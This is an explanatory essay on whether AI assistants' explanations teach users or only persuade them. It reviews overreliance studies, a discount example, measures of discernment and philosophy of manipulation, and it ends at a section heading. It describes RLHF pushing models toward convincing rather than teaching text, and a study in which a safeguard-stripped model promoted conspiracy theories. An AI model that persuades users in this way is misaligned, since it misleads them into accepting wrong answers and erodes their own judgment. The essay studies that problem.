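# Training AI assistants to explain so that users learn, not so that they are persuaded

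## What is the difference between an explanation that teaches and one that persuades?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. An assistant usually adds something to its answer, such as supporting details for a fact or the steps of a calculation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) calls this supporting material an explanation, in the everyday sense. It gives reasons why the answer is correct, but need not describe how the model arrived at it.

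An explanation that teaches leaves the reader better able to judge the answer and to handle similar questions alone, while one that persuades makes the reader more likely to accept the answer whether or not it is right. When the assistant is right, the two are hard to tell apart, because either way the user feels satisfied and goes ahead. But assistants also make mistakes, and they explain wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Researchers call it overreliance when a person accepts an AI's answer that is wrong.

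Developers influence which kind of text an assistant produces through training, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer pays raters to judge the model's outputs, for instance by picking the better of two answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments. Training then pushes the assistant towards outputs that the raters or the reward model score highly. Kim and colleagues think assistants probably explain so much by default because people prefer longer answers. If raters also prefer whichever answers convince them, training can push the assistant towards convincing answers too.

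Users may see several kinds of text called explanations. Many models generate a reasoning trace before the final answer, and some products show it in full or in summary. A post-hoc explanation justifies an answer the model has already reached. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer, but faithfulness does not determine whether it teaches. A derivation that a model wrote after reaching its answer can still teach someone long division, and an accurate record of the model's reasoning may be unreadable.

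### One question, two answers

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant the following: a coat is 20 percent off, and I have a voucher for a further 25 percent, so what is my total discount? Here are two possible replies. Text A:

> Your total discount is 40 percent. Retailers apply stacked discounts in sequence, which is standard practice across the industry, so the combined saving often surprises shoppers. With both offers correctly combined, you save 40 percent, an excellent result on a good coat.

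Text B:

> Your total discount is 40 percent. After the first reduction, you pay 80 percent of the price. The voucher takes a quarter off that, so you pay 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 of the price. For example, a 100-euro coat drops to 80 euros, then to 60. This assumes that the voucher applies to the reduced price. If the shop takes the 25 percent off the original price, the discount is 45 percent. You can check the voucher's terms to see which applies.

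Text A contains no obvious falsehood, but it leaves out the one circumstance in which its answer would be wrong and gives the shopper nothing to check. If 40 were changed to 35, it would read just as well. The same change in text B would make the multiplication wrong, and anyone who checked it would notice.

Text B also contains a method that works on other problems. For example, if a share price falls by 20 percent and then rises by 25 percent, a reader can multiply 0.80 by 1.25 to get 1, which means the price is back where it began. Solving a new problem with the method from an explanation is called transfer, and nothing in text A would help a reader do it.

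The comparison so far covers only the two texts themselves. Many readers may skip the sum in text B, and some may distrust the tone of text A, so finding out which text teaches and which persuades requires observing what readers do.

### Three measures

The experiment needs questions that the assistant sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Readers see each answer, with or without an explanation, and accept or reject it. They then take an unaided test, in which they solve new problems of the same type without the assistant. The experimenter records the share of right answers that readers accept, the share of wrong answers that they accept, and their score on the unaided test. The acceptance gap is the first share minus the second.

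The figures in this table are invented, to show how the measures behave.

| | Accept right answers | Accept wrong answers | Acceptance gap | Unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 40% |
| Explanations like text A | 80% | 72% | 8 points | 41% |
| Explanations like text B | 75% | 30% | 45 points | 55% |

Text A would rank first in an experiment that used only right answers, because it raises acceptance of them from 60 to 80 percent. But it also raises acceptance of wrong answers from 50 to 72 percent, so the acceptance gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 10 points to 8. Compared with readers who get no explanation, readers of text B accept more of the right answers and far fewer of the wrong ones, which widens the gap to 45 points. Text B also raises scores on the unaided test by 15 points, while text A barely changes them.

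Despite the fall from 10 points to 8, readers of text A are about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as they were with no explanation, but they say yes more often. Psychologists separate this ability from leniency with a measure called d-prime, which converts the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers into positions on the normal curve and takes the distance between them. The distance is 0.25 with no explanation, 0.26 with text A and 1.20 with text B. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) applies the same logic to AI models that grade answers. Its test set mixes 96 wrong answers with 84 right ones, so that a change in leniency is not mistaken for a change in the ability to tell right from wrong.

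Counting correct decisions, meaning right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected, is a flawed way to compare explanations because the count depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right half the time, readers decide correctly in 55 percent of cases with no explanation, 54 percent with text A and 72.5 percent with text B. If it is right 95 percent of the time, the figures are 59.5, 77.4 and 74.75 percent, so text A scores higher than text B. The two texts score the same when the assistant is right about 89 percent of the time.

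This is a real argument for persuasion. When the assistant is very accurate, and accepting a wrong answer is about as harmful as rejecting a right one, persuading people to accept more answers improves their results. A person who accepted every answer would do better still, at 95 percent. But the gain depends on the assistant's accuracy. Readers of text A still accept 72 percent of the wrong answers, and if the assistant gets worse or meets a type of question it handles badly, they are no better able to notice than before.

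The unaided test is needed because the gap alone can mislead. If an assistant added "I am not sure about this one" to most of its wrong answers and few of its right ones, readers would sort its answers well but learn nothing about discounts. Conversely, a good general lesson on percentages could raise test scores while readers in a hurry still accepted whatever the assistant produced. An explanation that teaches in the full sense of the definition improves both the gap and the test scores. The test also has to use new problems, because otherwise a reader could answer correctly just by remembering the number 40.

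Real experiments have produced results like those in the row for text A. Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that reliance on inaccurate predictions rose at least as much as reliance on accurate ones, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports no difference in overreliance between its explanation conditions. Asking readers whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for the three measures. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people rated a post-hoc justification as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer more often than any other text, although it was generated independently of the answer's reasoning.

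### Persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers drew similar distinctions long before AI assistants existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* sets out the usual scheme, which distinguishes manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion. Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving reasons, and most philosophers regard it as harmless or even admirable. Text B is an example. The term "persuasive explanation" is narrower and means a text that makes readers more likely to accept a claim even when the reasons for it are bad.

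Text A is harder to classify because it contains no lie and no threat. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) gives the closest philosophical description. In Breakey's case, a speaker wants to persuade a listener of something she sincerely and reasonably believes. She knows another true fact that he might take as evidence against it, and she deliberately leaves it out for fear that it would mislead him. He has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. Even if everything she says is true and her argument is sound, Breakey thinks she wrongs the listener, because she takes away his chance to weigh the evidence for himself. Her method also fails what Breakey calls a sunlight test, because it works only as long as the listener does not know about it.

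Breakey allows for exceptions. Nobody has time to mention everything, and a speaker may put her best points first. Lawyers and salespeople argue one side, and their listeners know it. So if a shop assistant keeps quiet about the voucher's terms, her guilt depends partly on whether the customer took her for a neutral adviser. Most people who ask an AI assistant a question probably expect neutral advice, so the salesperson's excuse is weak here.

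Breakey's conditions include a deliberate choice, however, and it is unclear whether a language model makes one. Klenk's account in *(Online) Manipulation* requires less. He argues that manipulation need not be hidden, though many writers define it as hidden influence. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York, and she feels guilty and cancels the trip. This looks like manipulation even if nothing is hidden. For Klenk, a manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so. He first called this careless influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he explains that he now speaks of indifference, because "carelessness" too often suggested laziness and manipulators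 can be painstaking.

Klenk does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. Parents manipulate small children daily, often with good reason. His account still fits assistants fairly well, because training that rewards only acceptance keeps good reasons in the text while they help win acceptance and drops them when something else works better.

The account is still stated in terms of aims. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, objects that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, and that in many cases of algorithmic curation, such as the selection of posts and advertisements on social media, nobody can identify one. A possible reply, in *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, is to ask only whether an influence is non-accidental, and to explain it by what the system optimises for. This makes the answer depend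 on the training objective, which developers know but outsiders mostly do not, and the same objective can produce texts with different effects. Measuring a text's effects on readers requires neither a theory of machine intention nor access to the developer's files, though it does not settle whether a given persuasive text wrongs anyone.

### Understanding and taking someone's word

Knowing that something is true is different from understanding why it is true. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, spells out the difference as a set of abilities. Her subject is morality, but the list fits the coat just as well. A shopper understands why her discount is 40 percent if she believes that it is, believes the correct reason for it (the voucher takes its share from an already reduced price), and can in suitable circumstances do six things:

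1. follow someone else's explanation of the 40 percent;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. work out the 40 percent from the reason;
4. work out the result in a similar case from a similar reason;
5. supply the reason when someone gives her the 40 percent;
6. supply the reason in the similar case when someone gives her the result.

A shopper who believes text A may be able to do none of these. She may still know that her discount is 40 percent if the assistant is a reliable source, because testimony can pass on ordinary knowledge. Hills accepts this, writing that nobody disputes that it is fine to trust a friend on factual matters. But testimony does not usually pass on the abilities, which people have to develop through practice. If Hills is right, text B by itself gives the shopper at most a chance to exercise the first ability, and whether she acquires the others depends on whether she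 tries the sum.

Hills retells an example from the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising it. When women explain to him why they call someone sexist, he can sometimes see it, but he cannot apply the word to new cases unless the sexism is glaring. He would do well on a questionnaire straight after the explanation and badly on an unaided test. Deferring to a better judge can be sensible, and Jones concludes that Peter should take the women's word for it. But deference troubles philosophers most on moral questions. Many find it odd to adopt a moral view purely because someone else holds it, even if the view is correct. An assistant that gives moral advice therefore has more reason to teach than one that calculates discounts.

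Other philosophers dispute parts of this picture. Hills compares understanding to know-how, such as the ability to swim. Sullivan argues in *Understanding* that the abilities involved are the ones people already exercise in ordinary knowledge of facts. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* finds Hills's conception too narrow, partly because it cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. These disagreements concern what understanding is and matter less for how to test it. Sullivan notes considerable agreement that constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions are part of understanding why something is so. An experimenter can test each of these abilities without resolving the disagreements.

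### Three hard cases

Defining teaching and persuasion by their effects should help us classify cases where intuition is unclear, such as conversations that use accurate evidence to talk people out of a false belief. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had them talk to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, for three rounds. With some participants, the model argued against the theory, under instructions to "very effectively persuade" them, and with the others it discussed a neutral topic. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent among those who heard the arguments, and it was still down two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

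It is unclear whether the model taught these people or persuaded them. It was instructed to persuade, but its material was accurate and the participants ended up closer to the truth. Measuring an acceptance gap requires true theories as well as false ones, and in 1.2 percent of cases the participant named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. Belief did not fall in these cases, and the difference from the false theories was statistically significant. That is encouraging, but the group was tiny, and the result may show only that the model had no good evidence against a true claim. The closest evidence of transfer is that belief in other conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. This drop could mean that people had learned to weigh evidence, or only that they had become warier of anything that sounds like a conspiracy.

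Later experiments also tested whether a model could increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a model argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. Arguments against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguments in favour raised it by 13.6, a difference in size that was not statistically significant. The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar results. Large changes were more common among participants who heard the case against, 16 percent of whom moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case in favour. On average, though, participants moved in whichever direction the model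 argued, which is characteristic of persuasion.

The researchers then told the model to use only accurate arguments. The case against conspiracies remained almost as persuasive, but the case in favour now raised belief by only 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less than before. The model's material had changed, and nothing suggests that the participants had become better judges. Belief still rose even though only 5.9 percent of the checkable claims in those conversations were plainly false, while 91 percent of the theories were. A selection of mostly true statements was therefore enough to make false theories more believable. The 2024 conversations are best described as persuading people of true things by honest means. It is unclear whether they also taught, because the study measured beliefs and intentions and did not test whether participants could assess an unfamiliar claim on their own.

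A sound proof that hides nothing can still fail to teach readers who lack the mathematics to follow it. They can only accept or reject it based on how it looks, and they would probably accept it just as often if one step were wrong. For these readers, the proof is at best a persuasive explanation. Mathematicians reading the same pages would catch the bad step and could use the method again. Whether an explanation teaches therefore depends on who reads it, and a developer who tests explanations on specialists learns little about what they do for everyone else. Lay readers may still be right to believe the theorem if people or programs they have reason to trust have checked the proof, but they are then relying on that check rather than on their own understanding.

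The third case is a clear lesson that teaches something false. Suppose an assistant tells the shopper to add the two percentages, which makes 45, and invites her to check the rule on small numbers. It says that 1 percent off a 100-euro coat, then another 1 percent off, leaves 98 euros, which is correct to the nearest euro (the exact figure is 98.01). The lesson is short and includes a step she can check, and she can now explain the method to a friend, but the method is wrong.

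On Hills's account, the shopper understands nothing new, however fluent she has become, because a person can understand why something is true only if it is true. The measures agree if the experimenter scores the test against the truth and chooses the problems with care. With large discounts, people who used to guess and were sometimes right will now be wrong every time. They will also reject an assistant's correct answer of 40 percent and accept an incorrect 45, which pushes the acceptance gap below zero. With small discounts and rounded answers, the false rule would pass the test. The learner's own impression is little help in detecting the error. In the first of the 2026 experiments, participants rated the strength of the arguments from the model that promoted conspiracy theories at an average of 4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the model that debunked them, and they reported hearing more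 that was new to them.

### One text can do both

Like text B, the false lesson has a worked step, an example and an invitation to check. An assistant could make it look even more candid by adding a caveat about the voucher's terms. The features of text A are no more reliable as a guide. Suppose a developer ends text B with a warm, confident sentence assuring the shopper that the calculation is certain. Readers might then accept 85 percent of right answers and 58 percent of wrong ones, and score 52 percent on the unaided test (these figures are also invented). Compared with no explanation, the gap between the two acceptance rates has grown from 10 points to 27 and the test score has risen by 12, so the text teaches. It also persuades, because acceptance of wrong answers has risen from 50 percent to 58. An editor might well prefer this version to the original text B. Only readers' decisions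 on wrong answers would show that the added sentence had nearly doubled overreliance, from 30 percent to 58.

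## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested the hope, older than AI assistants, that explanations would protect people from an AI's mistakes by helping them notice bad reasons. The AI advisers were about as accurate as the people they advised. Their advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve those decisions further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

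Many explanations from that period only highlighted the words or image regions that most influenced the system's decision. Language models write whole paragraphs of argument, which might help readers more.

### Questions people cannot answer themselves

Kim and colleagues tested this by giving 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictitious assistant called Theta. Every question had two possible answers, and the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. One asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (they do not). Participants did not know that Theta was right half the time. Each person saw every combination of a right or wrong answer, with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without three links to sources. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for both the right and wrong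 answers.

| Theta's response | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The gap starts below zero because the researchers chose questions on which the wrong answer sounds more plausible. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6, so the share of wrong answers people caught fell from 21.8 to 17.2 percent. The acceptance gap improved slightly, but Kim and colleagues do not report this change among their significant interactions. The experiment therefore does not show that explanations made people worse at telling Theta's right answers from its wrong ones.

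Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a seven-point scale. Explanations of right answers scored 5.52 on average and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. People were more confident after reading an explanation, even when Theta was wrong, and far fewer wanted to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65 percent of participants wrote a follow-up question if they had seen no explanation, compared with 28 percent if they had seen one.

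A study of medical images found a similar pattern among people without medical training. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes the study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Participants diagnosed skin lesions from pictures. Some saw only the AI's diagnosis, some also read a language model's explanation, and some saw example images of similar conditions. When the AI was right, explanations improved lay participants' accuracy by 13.4 percent, more than the other kinds of help did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 percent with an explanation and by 14.6 percent with only the diagnosis.

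The explanations often appealed to ambiguous features of the skin, which a lay reader could hardly assess. Participants often found even the deliberately poor explanations convincing. DHInsights gives no sample sizes and does not specify whether the percentages are percentage points, so its figures indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

### Sources and contradictions

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources, unlike explanations, both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, the latter from 78.2 to 68.2 percent. The links were real and relevant and led to mostly accurate information, which is not always true of the sources an assistant provides.

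Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When participants did click, they caught 37.0 percent of Theta's wrong answers, compared with 24.2 percent when sources were available but they did not click. They also spent about twice as long on the questions where they clicked. Because participants chose whether to click, some of the difference may arise because more careful people were more likely to do so.

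Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers back to 76.9 percent. Kim and colleagues suggest that a good-looking explanation may make people less inclined to look at the sources, though the fall in clicking was small and only marginally significant. As with text A, adding the explanation still leads to more correct decisions overall if the assistant is right more than about 57 percent of the time, based on the figures in the table. Current assistants do much better than that on most factual questions, so a developer who counted only correct decisions would keep the explanation and accept the overreliance.

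Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One claimed that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, but gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7 percent of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3 percent of those with a consistent one. Including the figures in an explanation can therefore help a reader reject its conclusion, much as the multiplication in text B would expose a wrong discount. But the contradictions arose by accident, and the researchers identified them only after generating the texts. Because the contradictory group had only three questions, differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

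In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. In the first round, ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those cases. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

### People with expertise

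The skin study also tested primary care physicians, who, according to DHInsights, were much more likely than lay participants to resist an explanation that conflicted with their own judgment. A physician who reads that a lesion has an irregular border can look at the border and disagree, while a lay reader may not know what counts as irregular. The AI improved the physicians' overall accuracy by 25.8 percent with the bare diagnosis and 17.7 percent with an explanation, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Explanations did make the physicians' confidence match their accuracy better, so they had a better sense of when to be cautious.

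Expertise made less difference in a field experiment on funding decisions. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues recruited 72 experts and 156 community volunteers to decide which of 48 proposals should go on to the next round of a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. The researchers randomly assigned each person to two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale.

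Screeners who saw a recommendation, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those who saw none. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4's objection was factual. When the objection was a matter of judgment, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts and volunteers responded similarly, but "expert" here meant an employee, sponsor or reviewer of MIT Solve, which is a looser standard than a medical degree.

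Following advice more often is good if the advice is good, so the experiment also needed a standard for judging the decisions. Proposals have no objectively correct verdict, so the researchers compared the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Their conclusions have changed as the analysis developed. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) covers 3,002 screening decisions and attributes the increased reliance partly to the mental load of rapid screening. In that version, Lane and colleagues reported that screeners made better decisions with either kind of AI help than without it, and that the rationale led them to follow the AI's advice more often without improving their decisions.

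The 2026 version is less favourable to explanations. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises it as finding that recommendations alone improved decisions compared with no AI, but the same recommendations with a rationale did not. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the 2026 version as finding that rationales led screeners to follow advice to reject, "substantially increasing false negatives", meaning proposals that the screeners rejected but the panel wanted to advance. Wright does not give the false negative rate.

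Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's account of the same paper, reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 roughly 75 percent of the time in both AI conditions, compared with 54 percent for screeners who had no AI. If those figures are right, the rationale only slightly changed how often people followed the AI, and most of the harm came from which recommendations they followed. The type of error matters in innovation screening because a strong proposal rejected at this stage is lost, while a weak one that passes still faces further review.

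Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4, which dates from 2023. A stronger model would probably recommend fewer bad rejections, but there is little reason to think its rationales would be less convincing. The screeners may also have known things about a proposal's setting that the model did not. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) addresses the danger that seeing an AI's reasoning will crowd out such knowledge. People often have private or local information that an AI cannot observe, and they need it to recognise when to overrule the AI.

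### Visual puzzles and verbal arguments

The results so far come from tasks where readers have trouble checking the explanation's claims. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared a visual task with a verbal one and got very different results.

The visual task used RAVEN matrices, which are patterns of abstract shapes with one panel missing. In the first study, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent, while average confidence on a five-point scale barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation then raised confidence to 3.81, but accuracy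 did not improve, at 48.8 percent.

In a second study, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 people into five groups of 20, one of which had no AI. Everyone solved ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. The study counted a recovery when someone rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one. People who read a language model's explanation recovered in 16.2 percent of cases, or about 13 out of 80. People who saw the probability that the AI assigned to each option recovered in 37.5 percent, or 30 out of 80. But the explanation group accepted more of the AI's right answers, 84.2 percent against 75.8 percent.

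This is only weak evidence of persuasion. The differences in recovery among the four AI groups just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the differences in acceptance of right answers were far from significant. Also, the explanation group got its answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, while the probability group got them from a specialised network called DCNet. The two systems probably made different mistakes, and Claude's may have been harder to catch.

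The researchers have retreated from a stronger claim. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the paper's first version was titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and stated that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance on AI. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers dropped the word "persuasion" and concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere.

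The verbal task used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty people in four groups of 20 each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which answered six correctly. One group read explanations that human experts had written for Bansal and colleagues' study.

| Help shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
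|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here explanations from the language model helped people use right answers and recover from wrong ones, and a merely persuasive text would not do both. The group that received these explanations was also the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60 percent. It scored 24 points higher than the group with no extra help. About two thirds of that gain came from accepting more right answers, and the rest from recovering more often when the AI was wrong. Participants still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

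The advantage in accuracy is large and statistically significant. The result for recovery is less certain, because Cohen and colleagues report the same value of the test statistic for both, and one is probably a copying error. With 20 people per group, the study needs repeating in any case.

### A larger test with reasoning traces

The results of the study closest to a replication suggest the opposite. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten LSAT-style problems with an assistant that was right on only five. One group saw only the assistant's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the model's reasoning trace, and the last saw the full trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer.

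| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the assistant (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries increased trust but did not improve performance. Compared with the answer-only group, people who read full traces trusted the assistant more and solved fewer problems. They also overestimated their scores more than any other group. In every group, people were only about 5 to 7 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, about the problems they got right than about those they got wrong, and this difference did not vary significantly between groups. Fernandes and colleagues report scores rather than how often people accepted right and wrong answers, so an acceptance gap can't be calculated from their results.

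The poor result for full traces is hard to interpret because the traces came from a different model. GPT-5, which was used for the other two groups, shows users only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers produced the full traces with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They selected problems on which the two models did equally well, but the models may still have differed in writing style and in the kind of mistakes they made. The button was another difference, though Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped, since it gave people a chance to think before seeing the answer. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the drop came from the length of the trace and how much from the model that wrote it. The comparison between summaries and bare answers is easier to interpret because GPT-5 supplied both. The results also don't depend on whether the traces were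 faithful, since participants had no way of knowing.

GPT-5's summaries left scores unchanged in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, while ChatGPT-5's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, which used the same type of question. One reason may be that Cohen and colleagues' participants had more room to improve. When they saw only the AI's answer, they scored 48.5 percent, although they could have scored 60 by copying it every time. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, the group that saw only the assistant's answers already scored well above the assistant.

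The texts differed too, because a summary of a model's reasoning may not be written to show a reader why an answer is correct. Incentives may also have affected the results. SmarterArticles notes that Cohen and colleagues recruited mostly people with a technical or scientific background and paid them for each correct answer. Fernandes and colleagues recruited from an online panel and promised participants a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores, which gave them less reason to study the text. The Fernandes experiment had about nine times as many people per group, so it is better evidence of what an average user gets from a summary. Cohen and colleagues' result suggests that motivated readers can get more from a text written to justify the answer, but it comes from a single group of 20 people.

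### Why do explanations raise acceptance?

Researchers have proposed several reasons, and they lead to different remedies. One is fluency, where people mistake a text that is easy to read for one they have understood. Fernandes and colleagues found some support for this. Both groups that saw reasoning rated the interaction as more interesting and exciting than the answer-only group did, and people who gave higher ratings overestimated their own scores more. Trust did not predict overestimation once the researchers controlled for these ratings. But they varied only the reasoning traces and did not manipulate enjoyment, so people who are generally pleased with themselves may have both enjoyed the task more and overestimated their scores more. Ratings of excitement are also only an indirect measure of fluency.

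*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* varied how persuasive the explanations were and found that this made no meaningful difference to the accuracy of people's decisions. That result is harder to explain by polish alone. The more persuasive explanations may also have slowed people down.

Alternatively, people may treat the existence of an explanation as a sign of competence, assuming that an adviser who can give reasons probably knows the answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. One said the lack of an explanation made the answer "too hard to trust". If this account is right, an explanation's content hardly matters. Researchers could test this with placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful information. Kim and colleagues used only informative,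 fluent paragraphs, so their results fit both this account and the one based on fluency.

The remaining explanation is that people check an AI's answer when they think it is worth the effort. SmarterArticles describes five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people overrelied on the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that earlier AI explanations may have failed because they did not make the AI's answer easier to check.

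This account fits much of the other evidence. A reader can compare an argument about an LSAT question with the passage on the screen, but has to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. Sources shorten the search for facts, and physicians already know what to look for in a picture of a lesion. In Lane and colleagues' experiment, screeners who clicked around more when GPT-4 objected on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when they had a rationale to examine. But Lane and colleagues did not control how much people clicked, and some may have clicked more because they already disagreed.

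Fernandes and colleagues see their results as evidence against the effort account. They take it to predict that long, demanding explanations will reduce overreliance, whereas the participants shown full traces performed worst. But if people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, a long trace should make them less likely to check. Some participants behaved this way. In the full-trace group, 35 percent described using the assistant as their main source of answers, compared with 28 percent in the summary group, and one complained that the responses were "so incredibly long".

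Of these accounts, only the one based on effort has support from experiments in which varying the supposed cause changed overreliance as expected. These experiments do not rule out the other accounts, since fluent text may be what convinces people that checking is unnecessary. Cohen and colleagues' comparison of pictures and words does not show which account is right either, because the task, the AI and the style of explanation all changed together. Fernandes and colleagues propose a better test, which keeps the task the same and varies only whether people can verify the answer with one click, for instance with a calculator or a search. If the effort account is right, the same written explanation should produce much less overreliance when the calculator is available.

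## Which kinds of explanation help people check an answer?

The effort account comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023). In this account, a person can solve the problem alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it, and chooses whichever option seems most worth the effort. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than solving, and if a right answer is worth the effort of checking.

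Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents and the assistant is wrong one time in five. A check that catches and corrects every mistake is worth 10 cents per question. If the assistant is wrong one time in fifty, the same check is worth 1 cent. On this account, people have less reason to check an assistant as it gets better, so they will probably accept a larger share of the mistakes it still makes.

### The maze experiments

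Vasconcelos and colleagues had people find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people managed alone in pilot studies. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path it showed went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could find the mistake.

In the first study, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Half saw only the AI's suggested exit, and the other half also saw its path highlighted. The highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes. It had no detectable effect in the small and medium mazes, though the researchers had expected one in the medium mazes.

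Another 170 people got the path in words ("left, left, up, right"). They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who got no explanation. This is evidence against the idea that any explanation raises acceptance by making the AI seem competent. However, a list of directions looks much less expert than a fluent paragraph, so the result may not apply to language models.

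The researchers then made the mistakes in the largest mazes as obvious as they could. For 16 people the path stopped at the wall, and for 15 others it turned blue from the wall onward. None of those 15 accepted a wrong answer, but they saw only about 45 wrong answers in total, so the true rate of accepting them could still be a few percent.

In a study of 114 people, paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze also reduced how many wrong answers people accepted. In the last study, 76 people could give up some of their pay for the AI's help. They valued the help more in harder mazes, and they valued highlighted paths more than written directions.

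### Making people think first

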